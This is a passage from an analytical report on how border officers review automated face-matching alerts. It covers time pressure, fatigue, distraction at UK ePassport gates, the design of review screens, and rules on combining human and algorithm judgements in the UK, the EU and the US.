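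The figures only weakly support the paper's title, which suggests that hurried people deferred to the machine more readily. Hua and colleagues themselves explain that people changed their answers more often at two seconds largely because more of their first answers were wrong, which gave them more disagreements with the machine to settle. For every 100 wrong first answers, people changed about 48 answers at two seconds, 49 at five and 46 at ten. This measure is rough, because some of the changes were from right to wrong, but it shows little sign that people deferred more as time ran short.

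For a border agency, the more important question is whether hurry makes people accept more of the machine's mistakes. When the machine had labelled a pair wrongly, seeing its verdict cut people's accuracy by 44% at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten, relative to working alone. This suggests that wrong verdicts do more harm under time pressure, but the difference could easily be due to chance, because there were only 258 judgements of such pairs at each speed. A larger experiment might well find an effect.

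How often people switched their answers depended much more on how sure they felt than on how long they had. When they had guessed, they switched to agree with a right verdict on 30% of pairs and with a wrong one on 33%. When they had answered "definitely", both figures were 6.7%. Certainty was not a good guide to accuracy, though, since about a quarter of the "definite" first answers were wrong. Confidence was also similar at all three speeds, so people in a hurry did not seem to notice how much worse they were doing.

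Another reason for caution is that Hua and colleagues had already run the experiment with easier faces, and the results followed the same pattern but were not statistically significant. The participants were also members of the public, and they had to answer before they saw the machine's verdict, so they could not save time by skipping the comparison, as an officer who already knows the verdict could. Hua and colleagues also describe an experiment with medical X-rays in which people who had an automated aid searched the images less when they were under more time pressure.

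A desk officer's deadline also works differently from the one in the laboratory. Published targets for passport control allow 40 to 70 seconds for each passenger, which is plenty of time to compare two faces if the officer has nothing else to do. But she also has to handle the passport, read the screen and ask questions, and she has to make up any time lost on a difficult traveller with the next few. Hua and colleagues cite research in which an overall deadline for a batch of faces, which is closer to working through a queue, harmed performance more than a limit on each face.

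### Watching for a long time

Accuracy also falls when people match faces for a long time, even if nobody is hurrying them. Breaks and changes of desk may not prevent this, according to *Face matching in a long task: Enforced rest and desk-switching cannot maintain identification accuracy* (Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues, 2015). This is a problem for agencies that rotate officers between monitoring screens and passport desks, because both jobs involve checking faces.

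Part of the decline may come from what people learn during a session, not from tiredness. In Mueller and colleagues' London experiments, people began to lean towards "match" within 40 pairs, probably too soon for them to be tired. After two hours at work, a reviewer has had time both to tire and to learn that nearly everyone is genuine, and a rest would not make her forget that. Lack of sleep is a further problem for shift workers. Beattie and colleagues (2016) linked poor sleep to worse face identification.

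An officer monitoring a row of gates has nothing to decide most of the time. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals. He asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps for two hours and to report the occasional double step. The participants missed more double steps after the first half-hour. The double steps were easy to see for anyone paying attention, so failing eyesight or lack of skill could not explain the decline. Psychologists still disagree about whether attention lapses in such tasks because the tasks are dull or because concentrating on them is exhausting.

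A reliable gate makes it harder for officers to stay attentive, because their checks rarely find an error. An officer who looks closely at a thousand passengers and finds that the gate was right every time comes to see close checking as wasted effort, and nothing warns her when the gate is wrong.

### Doing other work at the same time

The classic experiment on monitoring automation suggests that having other work to do is a large part of why people miss an automated system's failures. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers operate a simple flight simulator. The volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between good and poor for others. After about 20 minutes, volunteers with the constant system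 were missing many more of its failures than the others were.

Other volunteers, who only had to monitor the engine, caught the failures very well regardless of how the system behaved. People who divide their attention between tasks have to give some of them less, and it is sensible to pay less attention to a system that has had no recent problems.

This doesn't contradict Mackworth's result, because the sessions and signals were different. But it means an agency could shorten its monitoring shifts and gain little if the officer at the screen also has to answer the telephone and restart broken gates. Neither experiment involved faces, and a flight simulator is very different from an arrivals hall, so the size of the effect at a gate is unknown.

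### What British staff told inspectors in 2020–21

British guidance limits how long officers monitor ePassport gates because monitoring is hard to sustain. *An inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2022) quotes the instruction that monitoring officers should not operate the gates for more than 30 minutes of continuous passenger processing. A stint may be longer for operational reasons, but it should not exceed an hour. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, also recommends a maximum of 30 minutes but allows longer when there are natural pauses between flights.

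Staff told the inspectors that they rarely kept to these times and that stints of two or three hours were not uncommon. One officer thought three or four hours was "fine" and still felt effective, while another found it "difficult to concentrate after 2 hours". The first officer may have been right, but people often can't tell when they have stopped noticing things, and officers at the gates seldom find out what they missed.

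Officers also had more gates to watch. Until 2017 an officer watched up to five. Border Force then automated many of the monitoring officer's decisions and raised the number to ten, reasoning that each gate would now need less attention. If each gate passed one traveller every 20 seconds (an invented figure), ten gates would pass 30 travellers a minute, and an officer who divided her attention equally would have two seconds for each. In a stint of an hour and three-quarters she would see 3,150 people.

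The monitoring officer couldn't compare all those faces with their passports, and the guidance did not require it. It listed three main tasks for monitoring officers at the larger ports: making sure that only one person enters a gate at a time, dealing with watchlist matches, and reporting faults. The job therefore did not provide a second check on every face. A tired officer might miss someone following another passenger through the doors, but even a rested one would have been unlikely to catch an impostor who closely resembled the passport photo.

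Because of the pandemic, the inspectors made only a brief visit to Heathrow and otherwise relied on interviews and focus groups by video with staff at five airports. The long stints in this first report are therefore what officers said they worked, and such accounts can mislead. Referrals officers said they regularly used the face-matching cameras at their desks, but inspectors who watched them at work in 2023 saw nobody do so. By then, however, many of the referrals had nothing to do with faces.

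Heathrow did provide one clear example of distraction. Airports normally supply hosts, who direct passengers to the right queue and show them how to use the gates. Heathrow withdrew its hosts at the end of August 2020 to save money, and staff told the inspectors that roving officers had to do some of the hosts' work and might miss things. Several passengers carrying babies got into the gates, which they are not meant to use. Officers stopped each one, but on 13 September Border Force shut the gates in Terminal 2. The airport put four or five of its own staff in the hall, and the gates reopened two days later. Border Force said the problem did not recur.

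A baby is much easier to spot than an impostor, so the episode can't show how many impostors got through. But the problem stopped once someone else was managing the queue, which suggests that the officers' lapses had more to do with the number of people in the hall than with carelessness.

### Three airports in May 2023

When Neal returned to the subject, his inspectors could watch officers at work, and they spent one day at each of Heathrow Terminal 4, Luton and Stansted. Officers at all three said they regularly monitored the gates for more than an hour at a time. At Stansted the inspectors saw stints of an hour and 45 minutes, and staff said that managers usually rostered them for about 90 minutes. An officer at Luton had been at the screen for almost two hours, and old staffing lists there showed that such stints were common.

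Neal described the stints as three times the recommended length. That is fair if the standard is 30 minutes, but the longest stint the inspectors timed at Stansted was a little under twice the one-hour maximum.

Monitoring officers also had to deal with equipment faults. The gates at Stansted broke down four times in two hours, and one failure closed five gates for about 15 minutes. Each time, officers had to log the fault and try to restart the system while the other gates stayed open. The same combination caused trouble in the flight simulator, where people had to monitor one system while manually operating another.

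Roving officers had the most interruptions. At Luton they opened and closed queue barriers for airline crew, explained how to use the gates and sent ineligible passengers elsewhere. Border Force had installed a podium to help them concentrate on protecting children, but it stood at a narrow point in the queue, where crowds surrounded the officers. At Stansted the roving officer carried messages between managers and the airport's hosts whenever the gates failed. Border Force recommends at least two roving officers when more than ten gates are open. Stansted had 30 gates open and one roving officer, and managers admitted that sometimes there was none.

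British guidance tells referrals officers to assume that anyone the gates refer may be an impostor. At Luton, the officer had to check these passengers in a crowded, noisy corner of the hall while also dealing with airline crew, airport staff and passengers who needed special assistance. Some of these conversations became stressful. At Stansted, the desks faced the area where detained passengers waited, and the movement there distracted officers.

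Some of this was within the rules, because the guidance in force at the first inspection allowed managers to have referrals officers process ordinary passengers between referrals. This uses staff efficiently, but an officer may have to examine a suspicious face straight after a run of routine ones, with the next routine passenger already waiting.

#### Officers without radios

A radio would let an officer ask for help without leaving her post, but the roving, monitoring and referrals officers at Heathrow had none, so they shouted or waved to one another across the hall. Monitoring officers had a desk telephone for calling their managers, but they had to look away from their screens to see a colleague waving. At Stansted, three monitoring officers shared one radio. At Luton, monitoring and roving officers each had their own and could reach each other at once. Neal's report is inconsistent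 about whether Luton's referrals officers also had radios.

In one case at Heathrow, a referrals officer with no radio or telephone had to leave the desk to deal with a passenger who matched a watchlist entry. The monitoring officer called the managers' office on his own mobile phone. A manager arrived eight minutes later and asked whether anybody had called. At Stansted, referrals officers with a question left their desks and knocked on the window of the managers' office behind them, sometimes without closing the barrier.

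An officer who is unsure about a face needs a second opinion quickly. If she has to leave her desk while a long queue waits, she has a reason to decide alone, and the quickest decision is to let the traveller through. The inspectors did not report seeing this, but missing equipment could lead to a missed impostor more directly this way than through the general inefficiency they described.

#### What the inspectors could not count

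Neal concluded that border protection was "neither effective nor efficient". His evidence supports the claim that Border Force was breaking its own rules and that officers were often doing other people's work. It can't show how many impostors got in as a result, because the inspectors watched staff for short periods at three airports. They did not send test impostors through the gates or compare the mistakes of rested and tired officers, and they had no record of missed impostors to match against the rosters.

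The harm from time pressure, long shifts and distraction could be small, because few impostors arrive in any one hour and a good machine stops most of them. It could also be concentrated in busy periods, when queues, long stints and interruptions coincide. Observation alone isn't enough to tell which is the case.

### The one-hour limit

After the first inspection, Neal recommended that monitoring officers work for no more than an hour at a time. The Home Office accepted this in its *Response to the ICIBI's report on ePassport gates* (2022). It had already sent the instructions to managers again, and it promised to monitor whether they followed them. It rejected a recommendation to guarantee enough staff for two roving officers, saying that managers at each port should decide.

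By May 2023 the Home Office considered the one-hour recommendation closed. That month the inspectors found officers exceeding the limit at all three airports, and Neal asked the department to reopen the recommendation.

The instructions probably failed because the main problem was a lack of relief officers, not ignorance of the rule. At Luton, managers often sent the officer who was due to take over the screen to another job because the airport was busy, so the officer already there had to stay. New Zealand Customs had also begun with a reminder after the Nolan case.

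Shorter stints don't necessarily require more staff. Two officers who swap every half-hour cover the same four hours as two who swap once, but they change places seven times instead of once, and each change fails if the relief officer is busy elsewhere. A limit on stint length therefore needs either a relief officer whom managers can't reassign or a rule that some gates close when no relief arrives. Closing gates lengthens the queue, which gives managers an immediate reason to break the limit when they can't see any benefit from keeping it.

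The Home Office (2024) accepted the recommendation a second time and set a deadline of 31 March 2024. Local managers would address the problem while "bearing in mind the need to maintain business delivery", and Border Force would check the results. The condition about business delivery still allows the decision that caused the long stints at Luton.

The department said it had already acted on distraction by stressing the importance of the roving role to staff and managers. It also argued that when halls are very full, officers can't avoid passengers' questions and are right to answer them. This is reasonable, since helping lost travellers is also part of an officer's job, but it implies that the distraction will continue unless someone else is there to help. The department only partly accepted the recommendation on radios, and left the number at each port to a wider equipment review due to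 start in September 2023.

### Queues and faster gates since 2024

No published inspection appears to have checked the one-hour limit since then. The closest is a later chief inspector's report, *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK* (Tuckett, 2026), which examined how officers decide to turn people away. Staff said managers put queues ahead of this work and had pressed them to admit passengers they wanted to examine further. Managers had to report long queues to their superiors, while refusals attracted less attention. Tuckett found that some passengers were not examined further even though officers thought it necessary.

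This is stronger evidence of harm than a distracted officer at a desk, because these officers had noticed something and still admitted passengers under pressure from the queue. But most of their doubts were probably not about faces. The most common reason for refusing entry, in 53% of cases with a recorded reason, was that an officer did not believe the passenger was a genuine visitor. The inspection did not report how many, if any, of the reluctantly admitted passengers were impostors.

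In October 2025 the Home Office issued instructions for removing outdated immigration records that caused unnecessary stops and added to the work at the referrals desks. Staff still complained about such stops during Tuckett's inspection, which suggested to him that few of them knew about the new process.

Since 8 July 2026, children aged eight and nine have been able to use the eGates if they are with an adult and at least 120 centimetres tall. The Home Office expected this change to make another 1.5 million children eligible over the following year (*8 and 9-year-olds now eligible to use eGates*, 2026). Officers must check that each child is accompanied. Children's faces also change quickly, and when Britain first admitted 12- to 17-year-olds to the gates, that age group failed more often than any other, though only slightly more often than adults.

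The gates are getting faster too. Britain planned to introduce contactless gates, which identify a traveller by face without reading the passport first, from 6 October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Contactless EGates* (2026), they were to start with British citizens at East Midlands Airport and reach 13 airports by early 2027. UKNIP's *Brits to use facial recognition instead of scanning passports* explains that the gate searches a gallery of expected passengers, much as the American arrival desks do. Travellers it can't identify have to present their passports, and they see an officer only if that fails too. Because they get this second chance at the gate, referrals officers may get fewer false alarms from poor pictures.

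The change could make monitoring officers' work harder. The Home Office says the new process is up to 25% faster, and The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which carries the announcement, adds that officers will continue to monitor every gate. If each traveller takes a quarter less time and there is always a queue, a gate can pass a third more people an hour. The officer in the invented example, who had two seconds for each traveller at ten gates, would then have one and a half.

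Phil Douglas, the head of Border Force, told UKNIP that the new gates would free officers from routine immigration work to deal with crime, safeguarding and drugs, and make them "much more mobile". The one-hour limit should be easier to keep if managers use some of those officers to relieve colleagues at the monitoring screens. If all of them go to other duties, the officer at the screen could wait even longer for relief.

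## How the review screen and the order of decisions affect errors

Agencies decide what a reviewer sees on her screen and when. They also decide whether she settles the case alone or a rule combines her judgement with the machine's score or a colleague's opinion. Researchers have tested some of these choices on face matching. Other advice comes from fields such as fingerprint examination and may not apply to faces.

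### Judging before or after the verdict

If a reviewer records her own answer before she sees the system's verdict, the verdict can't influence that answer. Support for this order comes largely from other forensic work. For example, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* cites a study by Itiel Dror and colleagues of how computer search results can bias fingerprint experts.

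No published face-matching experiment appears to directly compare showing people the machine's verdict before they answer with showing it after they give a first answer. Carragher and colleagues showed the verdict before people answered, whereas Hua and colleagues asked for a first answer and then a final one. The experiments can be roughly compared by how much the verdict closed the gap between people's own accuracy and the machine's. It closed 71% of the gap in Carragher and colleagues' experiment and 36% in the first of Carragher and Hancock's, which also showed the verdict first. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, it closed 49% for people who had seen the faces for ten seconds. That figure falls between the other two, so it gives no reason to prefer either order.

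People may also stick to an answer they have already given, as participants who felt certain did in Hua and colleagues' experiment. But those participants might have resisted the system's verdict just as much if they had seen it first.

Reviewers who see only alerts know the machine's verdict, because a pair of faces reaches them only when the machine has found a poor match. An agency could hide the verdict by mixing in travellers whom the gate had passed. But in the hypothetical example of a million travellers, adding one such traveller for every alert would reduce the share of pairs involving an impostor from one in 106 to about one in 212, which might worsen the low-prevalence effect.

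### Labels, scores and stated accuracy

Mueller and colleagues recommend showing a similarity score because it made people more cautious about pairs close to the threshold. Carragher and Hancock found no clear extra benefit when they added a score to the verdict. The findings may differ because Carragher and Hancock's participants could answer only "same" or "different", while Mueller and colleagues' participants chose from six levels of certainty. A score that makes an officer less certain is useful only if her screen lets her act on that doubt, such as by sending the traveller for a further check.

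The scale used to display match scores also matters. The London system's raw scores ran from about −0.1 to 1, with a threshold of 0.3. Mueller and colleagues rescaled them so that the threshold fell at 0.5. They assumed this would be easier to understand but did not test it. A raw score of 0.35 appears as 0.54 on the new scale, which an officer could easily misread as a 54% chance that the faces match.

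Telling people to ignore the machine's output does not reliably stop it from influencing them. The students whom Fysh and Bindemann told to ignore the labels still did worse when the labels were wrong. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, tried the same instruction with similarity scores. They copied the screen of an Italian police system that searches more than ten million images and always returns 50 candidates. Their 180 untrained participants saw a face for five seconds, then looked for it in a list of 50 and could open any candidate beside the original. Some saw the candidates in a grid, some four at a time and some one at a time. A third saw no similarity percentages, a third saw one with each face, and a third saw them but were told to ignore them.

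People who used the grid got 67% of the lists right, compared with 56% for those who saw four faces at a time and 57% for those who saw one. The percentages made no clear difference overall. But among people who saw one face at a time, wrong picks from lists without the target rose from 24% without percentages to 44% with them, and to 52% when people were told to ignore them. Among people who used the grid, those told to ignore the percentages made the fewest wrong picks. These contrasts could be due to chance, because each group had only 20 people and each person judged five lists without the target. Telling people who saw one face at a time to ignore the percentages made them open far more side-by-side comparisons (47 on average, against 27 without percentages), but they were no more accurate.

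An agency can also tell reviewers how accurate the machine is, which somewhat changed how much people relied on it in Barragan and colleagues' second study. But overall accuracy is the wrong figure for an alert desk. The machine correctly classifies 99% of the invented million travellers, yet only about one in 106 of its alerts concerns an impostor. Displaying "99% accurate" beside an alert would badly mislead officers about that traveller, even though the figure is correct for the machine overall. Displaying "one in 106" would be accurate, but might encourage officers to clear everybody. Barragan and colleagues varied only the overall figure, so we can't tell from their results which statement would work better at a border.

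### The pictures and the live person

Experiments have often used small pictures. The faces in the 2015 study of passport staff measured 213 by 268 pixels, about two fingers' width at arm's length, and the student ID photographs in Fysh and Bindemann's experiments were smaller still. Neither study varied the size of the pictures, so they don't show whether larger ones would help. Enlarging a picture also can't add detail that the camera didn't record.

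There is better evidence that poor images make faces harder to match. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* cites research in which specialists' advantage over other people was clearest with good images, so a better camera might help the best reviewers most. An agency can also ask a traveller to look up and try again, which takes a few seconds, but it has to use the passport photograph until the passport expires.

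A live face may not be much easier to match than a photograph. The Sydney officers whom White and colleagues tested wrongly accepted 14% of false photographs in the live test, against about 11% for officers and students in the later test with photographs alone. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different pairs and only the live one had a time limit. But the officers in the live test couldn't ask questions or handle the passport. If New Zealand gained from replacing its remote review tool with an officer in the hall, the gain may have come mostly from the officer being able to do things such as these. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

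### One click or a written reason

An agency could let a reviewer clear an alert with one click, or require her to write down why she thinks the faces match. The idea that people take more care when they have to justify themselves comes from research on other kinds of decisions. In the experiments by Fysh and Bindemann and by Mueller and colleagues, people only had to choose an answer, so those experiments did not test the effect of requiring written reasons.

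The closest evidence from face matching is an exercise Lander and colleagues describe, in which novices improved by rating individual features first. Having the reviewer fill in a form about the ears, eyes and nose before she decides could change her decision, while a reason she types afterwards may only record the explanation she had already settled on, such as a new beard.

If the agency applied either requirement only to clearances, clearing a traveller would also take more work than stopping him. That might make reviewers more cautious even if they compared the faces no better. Giving reasons would add a modest 78 hours of work per million travellers, if reviewers clear about 9,400 alerts and spend 30 seconds on each reason.

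### Passport staff and lists of look-alikes

The most realistic test of people working from a face-matching program's output took place at the Australian Passport Office. The office's software compares each applicant's photograph with existing passport photographs and lists the most similar faces. Staff then decide whether any of them is the applicant, to catch people who already hold a passport in another name. A match is therefore a reason for suspicion, unlike at a border gate, where it supports the traveller's claimed identity.

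The 2015 study *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* used lists of eight faces from a database of more than a million passport photographs. Half the lists included an earlier photograph of the applicant. For adults, that photograph was nearly ten years old on average. Participants had 18 seconds for each list.

| Group | People | Lists answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
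| Passport staff who reviewed such lists daily | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% but caught no fraudulent applications. The passport staff checked an average of 60 lists a day at work but were no better at the task than untrained people. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, with no clear link to years of service.

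The examiners did better because they picked the wrong face less often. When the applicant was in the list, they were as likely as everyone else to say he wasn't. Their average is uncertain because there were only seven of them. The study also could not separate the effect of training from that of natural ability or the habit of discussing cases with colleagues.

In an earlier experiment without the 18-second limit, 36 students got 45% of the lists right for adults but 39% for children aged six to 13, even though the children's photographs had been taken closer together. This is a concern for British gates because eight- and nine-year-olds can now use them.

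#### Why a list is harder than a pair

The software selects the strangers a reviewer is most likely to mistake for the applicant. If only one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like an applicant to fool a particular reviewer, she would hardly ever meet one by chance. But a database of a million photographs would contain about ten, and the software would put the closest eight on her screen. The 2015 results fit this explanation, because people made just as many errors on lists that didn't contain the right face, where ageing could not have made it harder to find.

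A list also gives the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. If she has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting each of eight look-alikes, and the errors are independent, she will accept at least one of them 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). Eighteen seconds shared among eight faces also leaves her just over two seconds for each. And because one face is always the closest match, she may pick it without asking whether it is close enough.

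It is less clear how much harder a list is than a single face when people, rather than software, choose the faces in it. Naser and colleagues describe two earlier studies by the same researchers. In one, people were right 82% of the time with ten faces and 79% with one. In the other, they were right 66% of the time with ten faces and 84% with one.

#### What carries over to gates

Fysh and Bindemann warn against applying the candidate-list results directly to gates, where the operator sees one pair of faces and the machine has already accepted or rejected it. The 50% error rate doesn't transfer, but the effect of selection probably does, because the officer watching the gates is looking for impostors whom the machine has already scored as very similar to the passport photo. An impostor who sets off an alert received a lower similarity score and should often be easier for a person to reject.

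Systems that search a gallery of expected passengers, such as the American arrival desks, fall somewhere in between. If one stranger in 100,000 looked enough like the traveller to be convincing (an invented figure), a gallery of 400 passengers would contain such a face about once in 250 searches.

### Merging separate judgements

In all the designs so far, the machine gives advice and the person decides. An agency could instead have the two judge separately and let a rule combine their answers. The simplest rule is an average. Because people and machines use different scales, the researchers first stretch the machine's scores to fit the range of human ratings. If *s* is the machine's score for a pair, *s*min and *s*max are its lowest and highest scores, and *h*min and *h*max are the lowest and highest human ratings, then:

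rescaled score = (*s* − *s*min) ÷ (*s*max − *s*min) × (*h*max − *h*min) + *h*min

Suppose the machine's scores run from 20 to 100 and people rate pairs from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). A machine score of 90 converts to +2.25 on the human scale. If the examiner rates the pair −1, the average of the two is about +0.6, which still favours "same". If she rates it −3, the average is about −0.4, which favours "different". Neither the examiner nor the machine has a veto, and the more certain rating has more influence on the result.

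In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested this on 20 very difficult face pairs, 12 of the same person and eight of different people. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that someone rates a random same-person pair as more alike than a random different-person pair. Guessing would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect score is 1.

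| Who judged | People | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Best of four algorithms | – | 0.96 |

The facial reviewers are the most similar to border staff. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) reports that they made quicker decisions than examiners, for example when checking visa applications.

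When the researchers averaged one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores, the median AUC reached 1.0, higher than for two examiners together. Adding the weakest algorithm, which was about as accurate as the students, did not improve an examiner's accuracy.

The gain from merging scores is smaller than it sounds, because twelve same-person pairs and eight different-person pairs allow only 96 comparisons between the two kinds, and the best algorithm ordered all but four of them correctly. The examiners also had three months and their own laboratory tools. The number of impostors a merged score would stop depends on the threshold chosen, which AUC doesn't take into account.

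#### When merging makes things worse

In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) had 73 people rate 84 face pairs, then averaged each person's ratings with the scores of a network that had an AUC of 0.947 on its own. The combinations had a mean AUC of 0.962, but 18 of the 73 did worse than the network alone, and the worst fell to 0.874. On this test, combining helped when the person's AUC was within about 0.09 of the network's, so someone with an AUC of 0.855 could still improve the result.

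They then combined the machine's answers with those of only the people within that limit and used the machine's answers alone for the rest, which raised the average to 0.969. With the data from the 2018 test, the limit was wider (0.188), but combining everyone's answers with the machine's produced an average of 0.944, slightly below the machine's 0.958 alone. Giving an unskilled reviewer's answers the same weight as a good machine's can therefore make the result less accurate than the machine's alone, as can letting the reviewer overrule the machine.

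Research on doctors supports the same rule. Combining two doctors' opinions on mammograms or skin lesions was more accurate than relying on the better doctor only when the two were similarly accurate. But Phillips and colleagues chose each limit after seeing which one worked best on that test, so a new group of reviewers would probably gain less. An agency would also have to know how accurate each officer was. Both networks date from 2015 to 2017, so officers may improve a current network's results less.

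#### Averaging people

Averaging several people's ratings also improves accuracy and can make up for some lack of skill. In the 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues, the median AUC reached 1.0 with four examiners or three super-recognisers. Two facial reviewers together matched one examiner, at 0.93, but ten students together reached only 0.88.

Reviewers don't have to discuss the faces. In earlier research that the 2025 paper reviews, pairs who talked improved about as much as pairs whose ratings a computer averaged. Separate ratings suit a border better because the second reviewer can work in another building and can't simply defer to a senior colleague.

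### Two reviewers and a rule

An officer who clears or stops travellers usually gives a yes or a no, and two such answers cannot be averaged. An agency that uses two reviewers therefore needs a rule for when they disagree.

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of impostors and wrongly stops 6% of genuine travellers, and the agency stops anyone to whom either reviewer objects. An impostor gets through only if both miss him. If their errors are independent, this happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they always miss the same impostors, it happens 20% of the time, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In between, if *m* is each reviewer's miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors:

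share that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

The same formula gives the share of genuine travellers whom both wrongly stop.

| How the errors relate | Either can stop: impostors missed | Either can stop: genuine travellers stopped | Both must object: impostors missed | Both must object: genuine travellers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (*r* = 0) | 4% | 11.6% | 36% | 0.4% |
| Partly shared (*r* = 0.5) | 12% | 8.8% | 28% | 3.2% |
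| Always together (*r* = 1) | 20% | 6% | 20% | 6% |

In the hypothetical million travellers, the gate flags 95 impostors and 9,999 genuine travellers. One reviewer clears 19 of the impostors and stops 600 genuine travellers. A second reviewer, who can also stop people, then checks everyone the first one cleared. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, the second catches about 15 more impostors and stops 564 more genuine travellers, or 37 for each extra impostor. If they partly share the same errors, both numbers halve and the ratio stays the same. The second reviewer has to check more than 9,400 people, so the agency needs almost twice as much reviewing time.

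Reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because some pairs of faces are hard for nearly everybody. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, two separate groups' average ratings of the same pairs correlated at nearly 0.9. Individuals agree less than group averages do, so this figure doesn't give a value for *r*, but it suggests that the 4% is optimistic. People's ratings correlated much more weakly with the machine's scores, which is one reason a person and a machine can make a better team than two people.

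The way an agency sets up reviews affects whether two reviewers make the same mistakes. Showing both reviewers the same wrong verdict tends to push them towards the same error. Telling the second reviewer what the first decided is likely to do the same, since Howard and colleagues found that a label swayed people about as much when they thought it came from a person as when they thought it came from a computer. Pairing people who work differently might make their errors less alike. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that super-recognisers decide quickly and confidently and lean towards "same person", while forensic examiners work slowly and lean neither way.

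A gate with one officer reviewing its alerts already requires both the machine and the officer to object before it stops a traveller. An impostor gets in if either one passes him. In the invented million, 24 of the 100 impostors get in, 5 passed by the machine and 19 cleared by the officer. If a second, independent reviewer also had to agree before anyone cleared an alert, about nine would get in. If the officer and the second reviewer always made the same mistakes, the number would still be 24.

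## Rules on who may clear an alert

A second reviewer can stop only the impostors whose cases reach her, so an agency has to decide when the first officer may clear an alert alone. The loosest rule lets one officer clear an alert without meeting the traveller, as New Zealand did until 2019. A stricter rule requires the officer to examine the traveller in person. A third rule also requires another kind of evidence, such as fingerprints, so that the officer's opinion of the face is not enough. The strictest rule requires the first officer to send the traveller to a colleague, who makes the decision.

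Britain relies on an in-person examination, the European Union requires fingerprints, and the United States has required a second officer, though all three have exceptions.

### Britain: one officer, in person

The published British rules are in the Home Office's *E-passport gates* (2019), a redacted copy of the operating procedures that Border Force staff received in August 2019. Under these rules, the referrals officer should examine every rejected traveller "with special care" and consider why the gate rejected them when deciding whether to let them proceed.

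The published text does not require the referrals officer to take fingerprints, consult a colleague or get a manager's approval before clearing a face mismatch, though the redacted passages might. The text says that the monitoring officer must make a decision and "exercise discretion" when a face fails to match, but the Home Office redacted most of the explanation of what this involves.

The procedures also tell monitoring officers that they "can and should override the system" when necessary. Border Force probably had mainly in mind stopping people whom the gate has accepted, which officers may do, since the next sentence of the procedures is about keeping inadmissible passengers out. The quoted words alone could also be read as permission to let rejected travellers in.

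The rule depends on having an officer at the referrals desk. Where local arrangements call for both a monitoring officer and a referrals officer, the gates must not open unless both are present. If one is called away, managers may close the whole bank of gates. Ports without a dedicated referrals officer have to write their own procedure for clearing rejected passengers, so the published rules don't show who clears an alert there.

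### The European Union: fingerprints after a failed face check

The Entry/Exit System (EES) records short-stay visitors from outside the European Union when they enter or leave the Schengen area, a group of 29 European countries. On a first visit, travellers register their passport details, a facial photo and their fingerprints. On later visits, officers can check them against that record.

A consolidated version of the regulation behind the system sets out the steps (European Union, 2021). The border authority first looks up the traveller's details. If there is a file, the authority compares the traveller's live face with the stored picture or checks fingerprints. If either check fails, it must use the other. For travellers who need a visa, it compares the fingerprints with those in a separate visa database.

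If this verification fails, or if doubts remain about the traveller's identity, officers may search the system using fingerprints, alone or together with the face. Unlike a one-to-one comparison with the passport photograph, this search can reveal that the traveller has already registered under another name.

Fingerprint checks are useful here because they fail for different reasons than face checks. A new beard or ten years of ageing can make a genuine traveller fail a face check without affecting his fingerprints, and two sisters who look alike have different prints. But fingerprints can confirm an identity only if the passport's owner has already given them. The regulation's article on these checks doesn't require a second officer, so one person may handle the whole sequence.

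Officers can refer people for reasons other than a failed check. Another set of rules, reproduced by EU Monitor, allows the guard who supervises self-service kiosks to send a user to a border guard. If the kiosk and the gate are in separate places, the gate must verify the traveller's identity again.

#### When countries switch the system off

The fingerprint rule works only while the system is running, which it often wasn't in 2026. According to The Leader's *Ryanair Chief Brands EU Border System Rollout a ‘Shambles’* (2026), the EES became fully operational on 10 April, but countries could reduce or suspend some checks when queues became unmanageable. That general permission ended on 6 September.

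Rzeczpospolita's *Problemy z EES. Dziewięć państw może czasowo wrócić do ręcznych kontroli granicznych* reports that the EU then let nine countries keep switching the system off when it had problems: Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal and Switzerland. They may return to checking and stamping passports by hand until the technology works properly.

In some places, practice also differed from the rules. Shortly before the September deadline, LBC's *Fears of renewed queues for travellers* reported that the French software was still not working at Dover, the Eurotunnel terminal or St Pancras, and that Greek border officials seemed to have unofficially exempted British passengers. *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks* (Liang, 2026) reported that airlines and airports were asking in October for six further changes to reduce delays.

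An officer who checks passports by hand must again compare a stranger with a small photograph, without a stored fingerprint to confirm the traveller's identity. The regulation also allows manual checks when the system breaks down completely. Officers then record the traveller's details without biometric data and stamp the passport, and the missing data must be added at the next crossing. Like the British limit on monitoring stints, the rule is most likely to lapse when the hall is crowded.

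### The United States: no override at the first desk

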